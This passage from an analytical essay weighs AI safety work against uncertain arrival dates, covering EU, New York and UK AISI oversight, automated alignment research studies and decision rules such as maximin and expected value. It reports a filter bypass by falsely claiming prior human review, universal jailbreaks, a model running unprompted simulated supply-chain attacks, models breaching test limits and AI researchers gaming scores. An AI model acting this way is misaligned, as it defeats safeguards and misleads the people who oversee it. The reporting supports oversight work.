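| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for some, 2 August 2028 for others | 1 month at most |

The EU's duties for AI providers took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Until August 2026, it couldn't investigate a provider, order corrections or impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The New York Law Journal (2025) describes New York's AI law as going no further in substance than California's. New York's law requires developers to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

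A law starts to help only after it has taken effect and regulators have read the filings, noticed a problem and acted on it. If an EU investigation took a year from the first request for documents to a binding order, one that opened today would end just before the early arrival date. The Commission's power to obtain access to a model could help sooner, but only if it has staff who know what to look for.

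The European Commission's AI Office may not have enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, which is too late if transformative AI arrives early. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the Commission is hiring. For someone who wants to improve the EU's response by the end of 2027, helping the Commission hire good people quickly is probably more useful than campaigning for stronger powers.

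New laws could easily take effect after the early date. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about eighteen and a half months before it takes effect. A bill passed today with the same delay would start in mid-2028. California took only about three months from the governor's signature to the start date, so a state that hurried could still act in time.

Lawmakers can also postpone rules they have already passed. Companies originally had until August 2026 to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk AI, which cover uses in sensitive areas. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. The delay doesn't directly affect the EU's powers over general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risks.

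### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's history gives some idea of how quickly a government can build expertise. The UK announced a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, that November. In December 2025, the institute published a report on AI trends that drew on two years of testing, according to Beaumont. The tests must have begun around the end of 2023, about eight months after the UK announced the taskforce.

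By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models. DSIT (2026), AISI's parent government department, reports in its annual accounts that AISI has over 100 technical staff and access agreements with the major developers. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year. An opinion piece, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at $10 million, roughly a ninth as much.

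Government funding has continued. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports an allocation of £240 million in 2025, and the government added £120 million in its October 2026 budget. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts that budget's total for AI security at more than £415 million. The budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If the unit is set up as quickly as AISI was, it will start work around June 2027, half a year before the early arrival date.

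AISI's testing has led companies to improve their safeguards. Between May and August 2025, its staff met OpenAI about once a week to test safeguards against using AI for biological weapons. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request. Its attempts also triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker.

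Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work. Government testers found that falsely claiming a person had already reviewed a request could get it past Anthropic's filters. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic doesn't say which institute found which weakness. Both accounts come from companies that gain from looking cooperative, and NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Still, the descriptions are specific enough to be fairly convincing.

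It is much less clear whether AISI has changed a decision about releasing a model or a government decision. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own. That month, two ministers published a letter urging businesses to take specific steps to protect themselves. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, mentions the test and the letter together but doesn't say that the test prompted the letter. If it did, this is a good example of expertise leading to a quick decision.

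AISI's September 2026 findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seem to have had less effect. AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which target software that other systems depend on, without being asked and more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), it completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the public version may behave better. AISI published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have heard about it earlier, but there is no public sign that it delayed the release.

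Testing also carries risks. During an AISI cyber evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the limits of the test. OpenAI says it heard about this on 3 August and has called for clearer rules on who must tell whom about such incidents. Expert testers and a company that works closely with them still need to agree on these rules, so governments with less practice are probably further behind. AISI has since changed its security arrangements and says more work remains.

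Testing AI models will cost public institutions more each year. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said the length of some cyber tasks AI can do alone was doubling about every eight months. If the cost of a test rose in proportion, it would almost triple in a year. The institute could afford this for a while, but by 2035 it would have to find cheaper methods or test far less.

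Early arrival poses another difficulty, because AISI has mostly tested models that companies were about to release. A company that automates its own research would use its best models internally first and might not release them for months. *Common Ground* asks governments to watch for secret progress because of this danger. AISI can do so only with the companies' consent, since its agreements with them are voluntary. A company racing its rivals could withdraw that consent just when the government most needed the information.

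### How institutions lose their value

A new government can close an institution or reverse its policy. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days later. But the final version demands less of developers than the version the legislature passed, partly because of pressure from technology companies, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. State laws therefore give some protection against a hostile federal government, although a court or Congress could still overturn them.

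AISI has survived one change of government. A Conservative government founded it, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it, gave it more money, narrowed its remit and changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The UK must hold its next general election by August 2029, and must hold at least two by the end of 2035 and four by the end of 2045. If each election had a 15% chance of producing a government that closed the institute for good, AISI would have a 72% chance of surviving the first two and a 52% chance of surviving all four.

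Staff can leave even if the institution survives. AISI's leaders include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and who can usually earn more by going back. If a fifth of the technical staff left each year, 13% of today's team would still be there at the end of 2035 and about 1% at the end of 2045. The institute's later value therefore depends on whether it can keep recruiting, partly through fellowships, and whether it writes down what it learns. AISI publishes much of its testing software, including the widely used tool Inspect, so some of its work would survive even if the institute closed.

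Rules can also stop fitting the industry. The RAISE Act covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A new company with rich investors and few customers could train a very powerful model and stay below that limit. The EU defines general-purpose models partly by the computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10^23 basic arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. If better methods each year halved the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, matching a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations today would take about 10^23 by the end of 2035. The most advanced models would probably still use far more, but dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The Commission set this figure in guidelines, which should be easier to change than the law.

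Another country taking the lead in AI would do more damage than an outdated threshold, because AISI depends on agreements with companies that are mostly American. Combining the election figures with the Forethought estimator's chances of an American lead (95%, 80% and 50%) gives a rough chance that AISI exists and has agreements in the leading country: 95% in the early case, 58% in the middle one and 26% in the late one.

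The 26% estimate is too pessimistic for some of AISI's work. Anyone can test a Chinese model whose weights are public, and the UK would need practised emergency routines and well-defended hospitals whichever country had built the AI. Legal powers over developers would lose the most value. The EU could still fine a Chinese company that sold its models in Europe, but not one that stayed out of the market.

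A secret government project would be harder still to oversee, even in a friendly country. It would have no revenue or customers, so laws written for companies might not apply, and it could classify the information that auditors need. AISI's interim director was previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. Such connections might help the institute gain access to a British or allied project, but they would help little with a Chinese one.

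Some of this capacity would probably develop without extra effort. If Forethought's picture of 2035 is right, many governments may have built testing institutes by then. In that case, an extra expert hired now would add little by 2045, unless early choices shape later ones. The American state laws suggest they do, since New York closely followed California's approach within three months. People who help write a good early law may therefore influence later laws they never work on. They could also pass on mistakes, such as a revenue threshold that no longer covers the right companies.

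## Whether work aimed at one arrival date helps at another

Transfer is the share of a project's value that survives when transformative AI arrives at a date other than the one the project aimed at. If specialised work had high transfer, people could aim everything at the date they thought most important and lose little by being wrong, so nobody would need to look for robust work. Transfer to a later date can differ from transfer to an earlier one. For example, a safety test written for the models of 2027 might still be of some use in 2045, while an unfinished theory meant for 2045 would probably be of no use in 2027.

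### From early to late

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but he thought that most people in the field, or at least most of its talent, should focus on early arrival. At the time, he put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

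He argues that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage, partly because few people work on the problem now and it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. He also thinks that early arrival is riskier, and that most safety work achieves more when the risk is higher. He expects work aimed at early arrival to transfer "pretty well" and do little harm if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival tends to transfer less well to early dates.

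He gives no examples, but Cook's guesses about how fast research and influence lose value allow a rough check. The table shows how much value would remain from work finished by the end of 2027.

| Result of the urgent work | Left at the end of 2035 | Left at the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical research (loses 3% a year) | 79% | 58% |
| Research tied to current models (20% a year) | 20% | 3% |
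| Influence over today's AI developers (25% a year) | 14% | 1% |

On these guesses, Greenblatt is right about typical research but too optimistic about the other two rows. Those rows cover most urgent work, since a team with only a year usually studies the newest models or tries to persuade the companies that build them. Still, 3% is more than an unfinished project for 2045 would be worth in 2027, so he could be right that work aimed at an early date helps more at a later one than the reverse.

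The table also leaves out the researchers' later work. Forethought notes that direct work aimed at early arrival builds a research community, which could move on to other problems if AI takes longer. Suppose ten people spend 2027 on an urgent project tied to current models. By the end of 2035, their findings are worth as much as new findings from two researcher-years. If the ten leave the field at a continuous rate of 10% a year after 2027, they do another 55 researcher-years of work by the end of 2035 and 83 by the end of 2045. Most of them would probably have done this work without the project. But if two of the ten work in the field only because of the project, it adds 11 researcher-years by the end of 2035 and 17 by the end of 2045, far more than the findings are worth by those dates.

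An urgent project that hires newcomers should therefore transfer much better to other arrival dates than one that reassigns experienced staff, although the experienced staff would get more done by the end of 2027. Greenblatt seems to value this kind of investment. In another comment, he wrote that community-building and retreats deserve more investment because flexible people who try hard to do good are very useful. He was talking more about the wider community concerned with humanity's long-term future than about AI safety in particular.

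Urgent work can also do harm if AI arrives late. Ord advises people to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if many years pass without transformative AI. A campaign that wins attention in 2027 by predicting disaster within a year might be ignored in 2032. A company that expects AI soon might try to build it first to make sure it is safe, and so speed up the race.

### Whether the rest can wait

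Another argument for putting urgent work first doesn't depend on that work also helping if AI arrives late. People have to do the urgent work now in case AI arrives early, and if it arrives late, they will still have time for everything else. So they should do the urgent work now and start on the rest once the early date has passed.

A late start harms slow work most, which weakens this argument. Suppose the two invented projects from earlier, the testing team (X) and the graduate programme (Y), each start at the end of 2028 instead of 2026.

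| | Value lost if AI arrives by the end of 2035 | Value lost if AI arrives by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Project X, two years late | 11% | 1% |
| Project Y, two years late | 57% | 30% |

The testing team could wait with little loss if AI arrived late, but under this argument it should start now. The argument also implies postponing the graduate programme, which would lose more than half its value in the middle case.

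A new research field can take years to build. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments are keen to hire them. If Dafoe had waited until governments wanted such people, there would have been very few to hire.

The steps in making a treaty are hard to do in parallel, because governments have to agree on a text before they can ratify it, and they usually ratify it before inspections begin. If these steps took nine years, an effort that started now would finish just before the end of 2035, while one that started in 2028 would miss that date.

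Careers also take years to build, so someone who needs eight years to rise through a ministry has to start by 2026 to be in place by 2034. Forethought argues that supporting candidates for state or junior national offices is worth more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates would have time to use those offices as stepping stones. It also expects that building a strong AI safety community in China would take a long time and would matter more if AI arrives later.

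The early date may also keep moving. Someone who postpones slow work because transformative AI could arrive within two years may have the same reason to postpone it again in 2028, and again in 2030. If AI arrives in 2035, they will never have started, even though they had enough time when they first postponed the work.

The argument is still reasonable for an individual who is good at urgent work and whose slower projects would lose little from a delay. It doesn't work for the whole field, because if everyone followed it, nobody would start the projects that take ten years.

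### Handing over unfinished research

Work aimed at a late arrival date often has no value at an early one because it is unfinished. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 essay, suggests that such work could still help if AI becomes able to do alignment research before it transforms the world, because people could direct the AI to continue what humans had begun. Without unfinished agendas to give it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

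This argument applies to research that humans would need decades to complete, and it holds even for someone who is sure that AI will arrive soon. The essay's main examples are decision theory and agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. Interpretability tools could be handed over too, but the argument matters less for them because some are already in use.

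How much earlier human work helps depends on how long people can use AI researchers before AI becomes too powerful to control. Suppose a research agenda has six steps left that must be done in order, and an AI team needs a month for each. If people have four months, the agenda fails unless humans have already completed two of the steps. If they have a year, having completed those two steps only brings the result forward by two months.

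Forethought expects little time to use controlled AI labour if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, but thinks there could be a long period for this if it arrives late. So AI systems are least likely to have time to complete unfinished research in the early case, when it most needs to be handed over to them.

Someone must also choose the agenda and pay for the computing. One commenter on the essay warned that AI companies probably wouldn't assign their AI researchers to an agenda their leaders didn't respect. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models, because no company stays far ahead for long. Others expected companies to keep most of their computing for their own research, or to restrict access once models became dangerous enough.

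There is already some evidence of restricted access. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to include Anthropic's strongest model in their experiments for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, but couldn't because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research. They are trying to get access for later experiments, but an independent theorist with an unfashionable agenda might find that harder.

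People also need to be able to trust the research that AIs produce. A scheming AI, which pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goals, might sabotage the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the work could fail even without sabotage. Alignment includes many vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Humans and AI could miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that the next model was safe. That would probably be worse than finding no solution, because people who know they have failed can still decide to stop.

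*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that AI could do a huge amount of the experimental work on better ways to evaluate AI research. Such automation would help less with agent foundations, because even when a computer can check a proof, someone still has to judge whether the definitions in it describe the AI systems that matter. One commenter on the 2025 essay therefore thought humans should concentrate on ways to verify an approach and on evidence about whether it could ever work.

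A more sceptical commenter guessed that a short timeline makes long-term research about ten times less useful, even allowing for handover. The commenter also worried that a flawed agenda could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that people already doing this research have an obvious motive to believe the argument. A factor of ten is plausible. Handover needs AI that is capable, AI that is trustworthy, enough time and computing power, and an agenda clear enough to continue. If each of these four conditions independently had a 56% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 10%.

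### Automated research with a clear score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on capability. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were asked to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Humans will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI team reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

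The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which the AI team had worked on when it developed the method. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no statistically significant improvement when researchers tried one of the team's leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems. The AI team tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets it was given.

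A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of existing research, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and shared the results, for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. Its score on each benchmark, or standard test, was

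(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The AI researchers tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

On all ten problems, the top method improved the model's results on another benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. A method needs this kind of transfer to remain useful beyond the model it was developed on, though a model of similar design and a few times the size is still very close to the original.

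For comparison, 28 human safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the AI, because the humans couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Running the model cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a human.

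Chen and colleagues then tested something close to a handover by starting 30 new runs from the human ideas, one per run. The AI had to try the idea faithfully before it could improve it or abandon it for something better. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the AI chose its own direction. Giving five AI researchers five different human ideas didn't help either.

This differs from the April result, in which Wen and colleagues found that giving each AI researcher a different starting point helped a lot, even one as vague as a suggestion to use interpretability tools. A newer model may need less direction, but the two studies also used different problems and set-ups, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

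Neither result shows that the AI could do without earlier human research. Every run in the August comparison began with the same survey of published work. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the AI closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They tried this only once, so the exact difference isn't reliable. But 98% of the methods that the AI proposed for sycophancy built on an approach from a 2023 paper. Published research had shaped the AI's search so much that another human suggestion may have added little.

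The results were easier to trust here than they would be in open-ended research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. They caution that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might succeed.

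### Automated research without one

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on questions that had no score to maximise. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The human authors wrote down each paper's central question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days to write its own paper, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments.

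The original authors reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to their own computing environment. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents gave up on these hypotheses after weak tests with small or artificial datasets.

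The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and used the rest of its time to argue that no good detector of the kind it sought existed. One of its reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers found many of the same faults that the human experts did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

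Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The failures were similar, except that this agent spent its $3,000 too fast and ran out in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some members of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and the paper discloses this as a possible bias. But the reviews describe specific and serious faults, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may not still hold at the end of 2027.

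### Whether AI raises the value of earlier work or replaces it

AI is already taking over some of the work of proposing and testing methods for problems with a good benchmark. A person who spent 2027 inventing another way to reduce sycophancy would be competing with AI that can try hundreds of ideas in two days. Such work is therefore a poor choice if transformative AI arrives late, even though it might look useful now.

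Chen and colleagues see building benchmarks as a human job, and point out that new or rare failures have none for AI researchers to work on. Someone who builds a good test for a neglected failure could set many AI researchers to work on it within days. But the same test might be too easy for the models of 2035 and need replacing.

The evidence on open-ended questions is less direct. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could answer a question from the beginning and deliberately withheld the original findings, so they didn't test whether it could continue a half-finished project. Human notes might supply what the agents lacked: which early failures to ignore, which datasets are good enough and what would count as an answer. But the agents also forgot explicit instructions as the days went by and didn't make good use of correct criticism. An agent that treated human notes the same way would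 gain little from them.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether notes from unfinished projects help AI agents. They could give some agents only the research question and others the authors' notes from halfway through the project, then have the authors grade the resulting papers without knowing which agents had the notes. If the agents with notes did much better, unfinished research would have a real chance of keeping some value even if transformative AI arrived early. Until someone runs such a test, the best reason to write good notes is that they take a few days and would also help human successors if AI took until 2045.

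## Choosing between projects when the arrival date is unknown

People have to choose safety projects before they know when transformative AI will arrive. Work that keeps its value whenever AI arrives ranks well if they judge each project by the arrival date that suits it least, but it often does poorly if they compare average value across possible dates.

Consider three invented projects. A aims at early arrival, B aims at late arrival, and R is robust.

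| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Project B | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Project R | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

Four well-known decision rules give these results:

| Rule | How to apply it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Find each project's worst value and choose the project whose worst value is highest | R (worst values: A 2, B 0, R 4) |
| Minimax regret | At each date, subtract the project's value from the best value available. Choose the project whose largest gap is smallest | R (largest gaps: A 10, B 10, R 7) |
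| Robust satisficing | Decide what value is good enough, here 3.5, and choose the project that reaches it at the most dates | R (A and B reach it at two dates, R at three) |
| Expected value | Multiply each value by the probability of its date, and add up | B if the probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%; A if they are 50%, 30% and 20% |

R wins under all the rules that ignore probabilities and loses under the one that uses them.

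### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this kind of worst-case reasoning in the 1940s by treating a decision as a game against nature. He thought it reasonable for someone who has no probabilities to work with. Its appeal is that it offers a guarantee without requiring a forecast, since R is worth at least 4 whenever AI arrives.

The guarantee can mean giving up a lot of value in other cases, because only the worst value counts. If B were worth 1,200 in the late case instead of 12, R would still rank above it, and so would even a project worth 1 at every date.

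A softer version, the Hurwicz rule, takes a weighted average of each project's worst and best values. R wins only if the weight on the worst value is above about 71%. A wins if that weight is between 50% and 71%, and B wins if it is lower. The middle values still don't affect the choice. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) similarly object that when these rules are applied to a range of forecasts, the most extreme forecasts determine the choice, however many moderate ones support a different one.

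### Minimax regret

In the early 1950s, Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed comparing regrets. A project's regret is the gap between what it achieves and what the best available project would have achieved for the same arrival date.

Minimax regret avoids one of maximin's faults. Suppose nobody could do much about a 2027 arrival, so that A, B and R were worth only 1, 0 and 0.5 in the early case. Maximin would favour A, which is worth one point more than B in 2027 but ten points less in 2045. Minimax regret would favour B, whose largest regret would be 1.

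Regret is also central to Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed around 2000 at RAND, an American research institute. Analysts simulate many futures, calculate each policy's regret in each, and look for policies with small regret in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two. The study used 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent the plausible futures, and worked out the conditions in which the combination did better than taxes alone. Lempert and colleagues defend the use of regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards.

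The main objection is that adding a project nobody chooses can change which project ranks first. Suppose someone proposes project C, which is worth 16 if AI arrives in 2035 and nothing otherwise. It might support a politician who is likely to hold high office only around then.

| | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 12 |
| Project B | 10 | 10 |
| Project R | 7 | 11.5 |
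| Project C | – | 12 |

Adding C changes the choice from R to B, even though C ties for last. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to reject regret measures, partly because people can divide any policy into as many options as they like. The problem is especially serious in AI safety, where nobody has a complete list of possible projects.

Ord has a different objection. His July 2026 list of common mistakes about AI timelines includes choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that maximises impact. People imagine spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, and avoid long projects so that they won't feel like a "chump". But that feeling wouldn't show that the decision was wrong. A long project that would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternative is still the right choice even if the risk of early arrival halves its expected value.

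Ord is mostly criticising the feeling of regret, whereas Savage's regret is a difference in value. The feeling is also lopsided, because wasted work is easier to imagine than missed opportunities. In the table, by contrast, B's regret in 2027 and A's regret in 2045 are both 10.

His point still applies to the formal rule, because minimax regret doesn't depend on how likely each date is. B's regret of 10 in 2027 counts the same whether the chance of early arrival is 1% or 50%. If people instead weighted each regret by the probability of its date and minimised the total, they would always make the same choice as under expected value, because the best value available at each date is the same whichever project they pick.

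### Robust satisficing

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) argue that trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive when people don't know the probabilities. They propose asking what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces it in the widest range of circumstances.

The result depends heavily on the threshold for what counts as good enough. R wins alone if the threshold is above 2 and no higher than 4. At 2 or below, A also passes at every date. Between 4 and 4.5, B ties with R, and from there up to 6, B wins alone. Someone who already wants R or B can therefore usually find a threshold that favours it.

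Lempert's group usually defines the threshold as a small regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the group on where to set it. They prefer a fixed level of value, because adding another option then can't change whether an existing one passes. They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

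Avoiding catastrophe would be a natural threshold for AI safety too, but it applies to everyone's work combined. Whether a project worth 3.5 is enough depends on what others do, so a single project has no obvious threshold of its own.

Someone who accepts that robustness matters could still ask why we should aim for a good enough project instead of the best one. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to voting, in which each plausible forecast is a voter. Under a rule Martin Starr proposed in 1966, each forecast votes for the project it gives the highest expected value, as in an ordinary election. Under robust satisficing, each forecast votes for every project it rates as good enough, as in approval voting.

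Counting every possible division of probability among the three dates equally gives these shares of the vote:

| | Vote for the best project | Approval at a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 42% | 75% |
| Project B | 58% | 78% |
| Project R | 0% | 100% |

The advantage of approval voting is that similar projects don't split the vote. If B came in two almost identical versions, each might get 29% of the votes for the best project, and A would win with 42%. With approval voting, both versions would normally get votes from the same forecasts, so the split would make no difference.

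But this is only an argument against one other voting system. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that a third system with no threshold may be better than both. In head-to-head votes, for example, B would beat A by 58% to 42% and R by 74% to 26%. R's perfect approval score also depends on where the threshold is set. R's expected value can never exceed 5, so it would get no votes if the threshold were any higher than that.

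Counting forecasts like this may also reintroduce probabilities. Savage pointed out that someone who assigns a probability to each forecast can average the forecasts into a single one. If all the forecasts count equally, the average gives each of the three dates a one-third chance. The expected values are then 5.3 for A, 6 for B and 4.5 for R, so B ranks first.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if the evidence supports only a range of forecasts, no single forecast in the range is the correct one, and the share of forecasts that favours a project isn't a probability. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and it doesn't work for counting dates, because AI will arrive at only one of them. At a threshold of 3.5, the reply isn't needed to defend R, which passes at all three dates and so wins however much weight each date gets. The problem arises only when every project fails at one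 or more dates.

Lempert's group said that people should test whether its method leads to better decisions, but Mogensen and Thorstad note that the method is too new for anyone to have seen its long-run results.

### Expected value

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, recommends using expected value even when the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad quote his advice to "do your best with probabilities and values". The advantage of this approach is that a 1% chance of early arrival gets only 1% of the weight, whereas under maximin it could determine which project to choose.

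R can't win this way, whatever the probabilities. Let E, M and L be the probabilities of early, middle and late arrival. R beats B only if

E > 0.375 × M + 1.75 × L

and beats A only if

E < 0.083 × M + 0.5 × L

R can't beat both A and B under the same forecast, because when early arrival is likely enough for R to overtake B, A is already ahead of both. This result depends on the invented numbers, and a robust project worth 6 at every date would win under some forecasts. But anyone who recommends a project like R must be relying on something other than expected value.

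The usual reason for doing so is that the best choice under one forecast may be poor or even catastrophic under another that the evidence doesn't rule out. For example, suppose someone thinks either of the two forecasts in the table of rules could be right.

| | Expected value at 20/40/40 | Expected value at 50/30/20 | Lower of the two | Largest shortfall from the best project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
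| Project A | 4.4 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Project B | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Project R | 4.6 | 4.35 | 4.35 | 2.6 |

A comes first when we compare the projects by the lower of their two expected values, and B comes first when we compare them by their largest shortfall. The margins are small, but R doesn't come first on either measure, even though this person never had to settle on a single forecast. R won under maximin and minimax regret because applying those rules meant treating each date as if it might be certain. Someone who is unsure about the date but confident that no single date is certain has much less reason to choose R.

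Most people seem to be in that position with AI. Lempert and colleagues recommend robustness for deep uncertainty, which includes cases where people can list the possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood. They accept that people should optimise when the risks are well defined. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an intermediate level, where people can defend a range of probabilities but not an exact number. Arrival dates fit this level best, since forecasters give probabilities that differ widely.

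The forecasts differ enough to change the choice. If middle arrival has a 40% chance, project A is better than project B when the chance of early arrival exceeds 34%. Ord puts that chance below 10%, which favours B. In November, the AI Futures Project estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which mostly favours A.

### What a better outcome is worth at each date

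An expected-value calculation also has to include leverage, the difference each point makes. Ten points in 2027 are worth more than six in 2035 only if a point makes the same difference at both dates. Forethought divides this difference into two kinds. Work against an AI takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

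Forethought's Mia and Will then estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. They assumed that almost all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one, and that this requires four things to go right. They gave each a probability, assuming no takeover and that the earlier things had gone right, and multiplied the four probabilities.

| Probability of | Mia: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Will: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
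|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as pandemics or a major war | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough power going to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Those people thinking well and bargaining successfully with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
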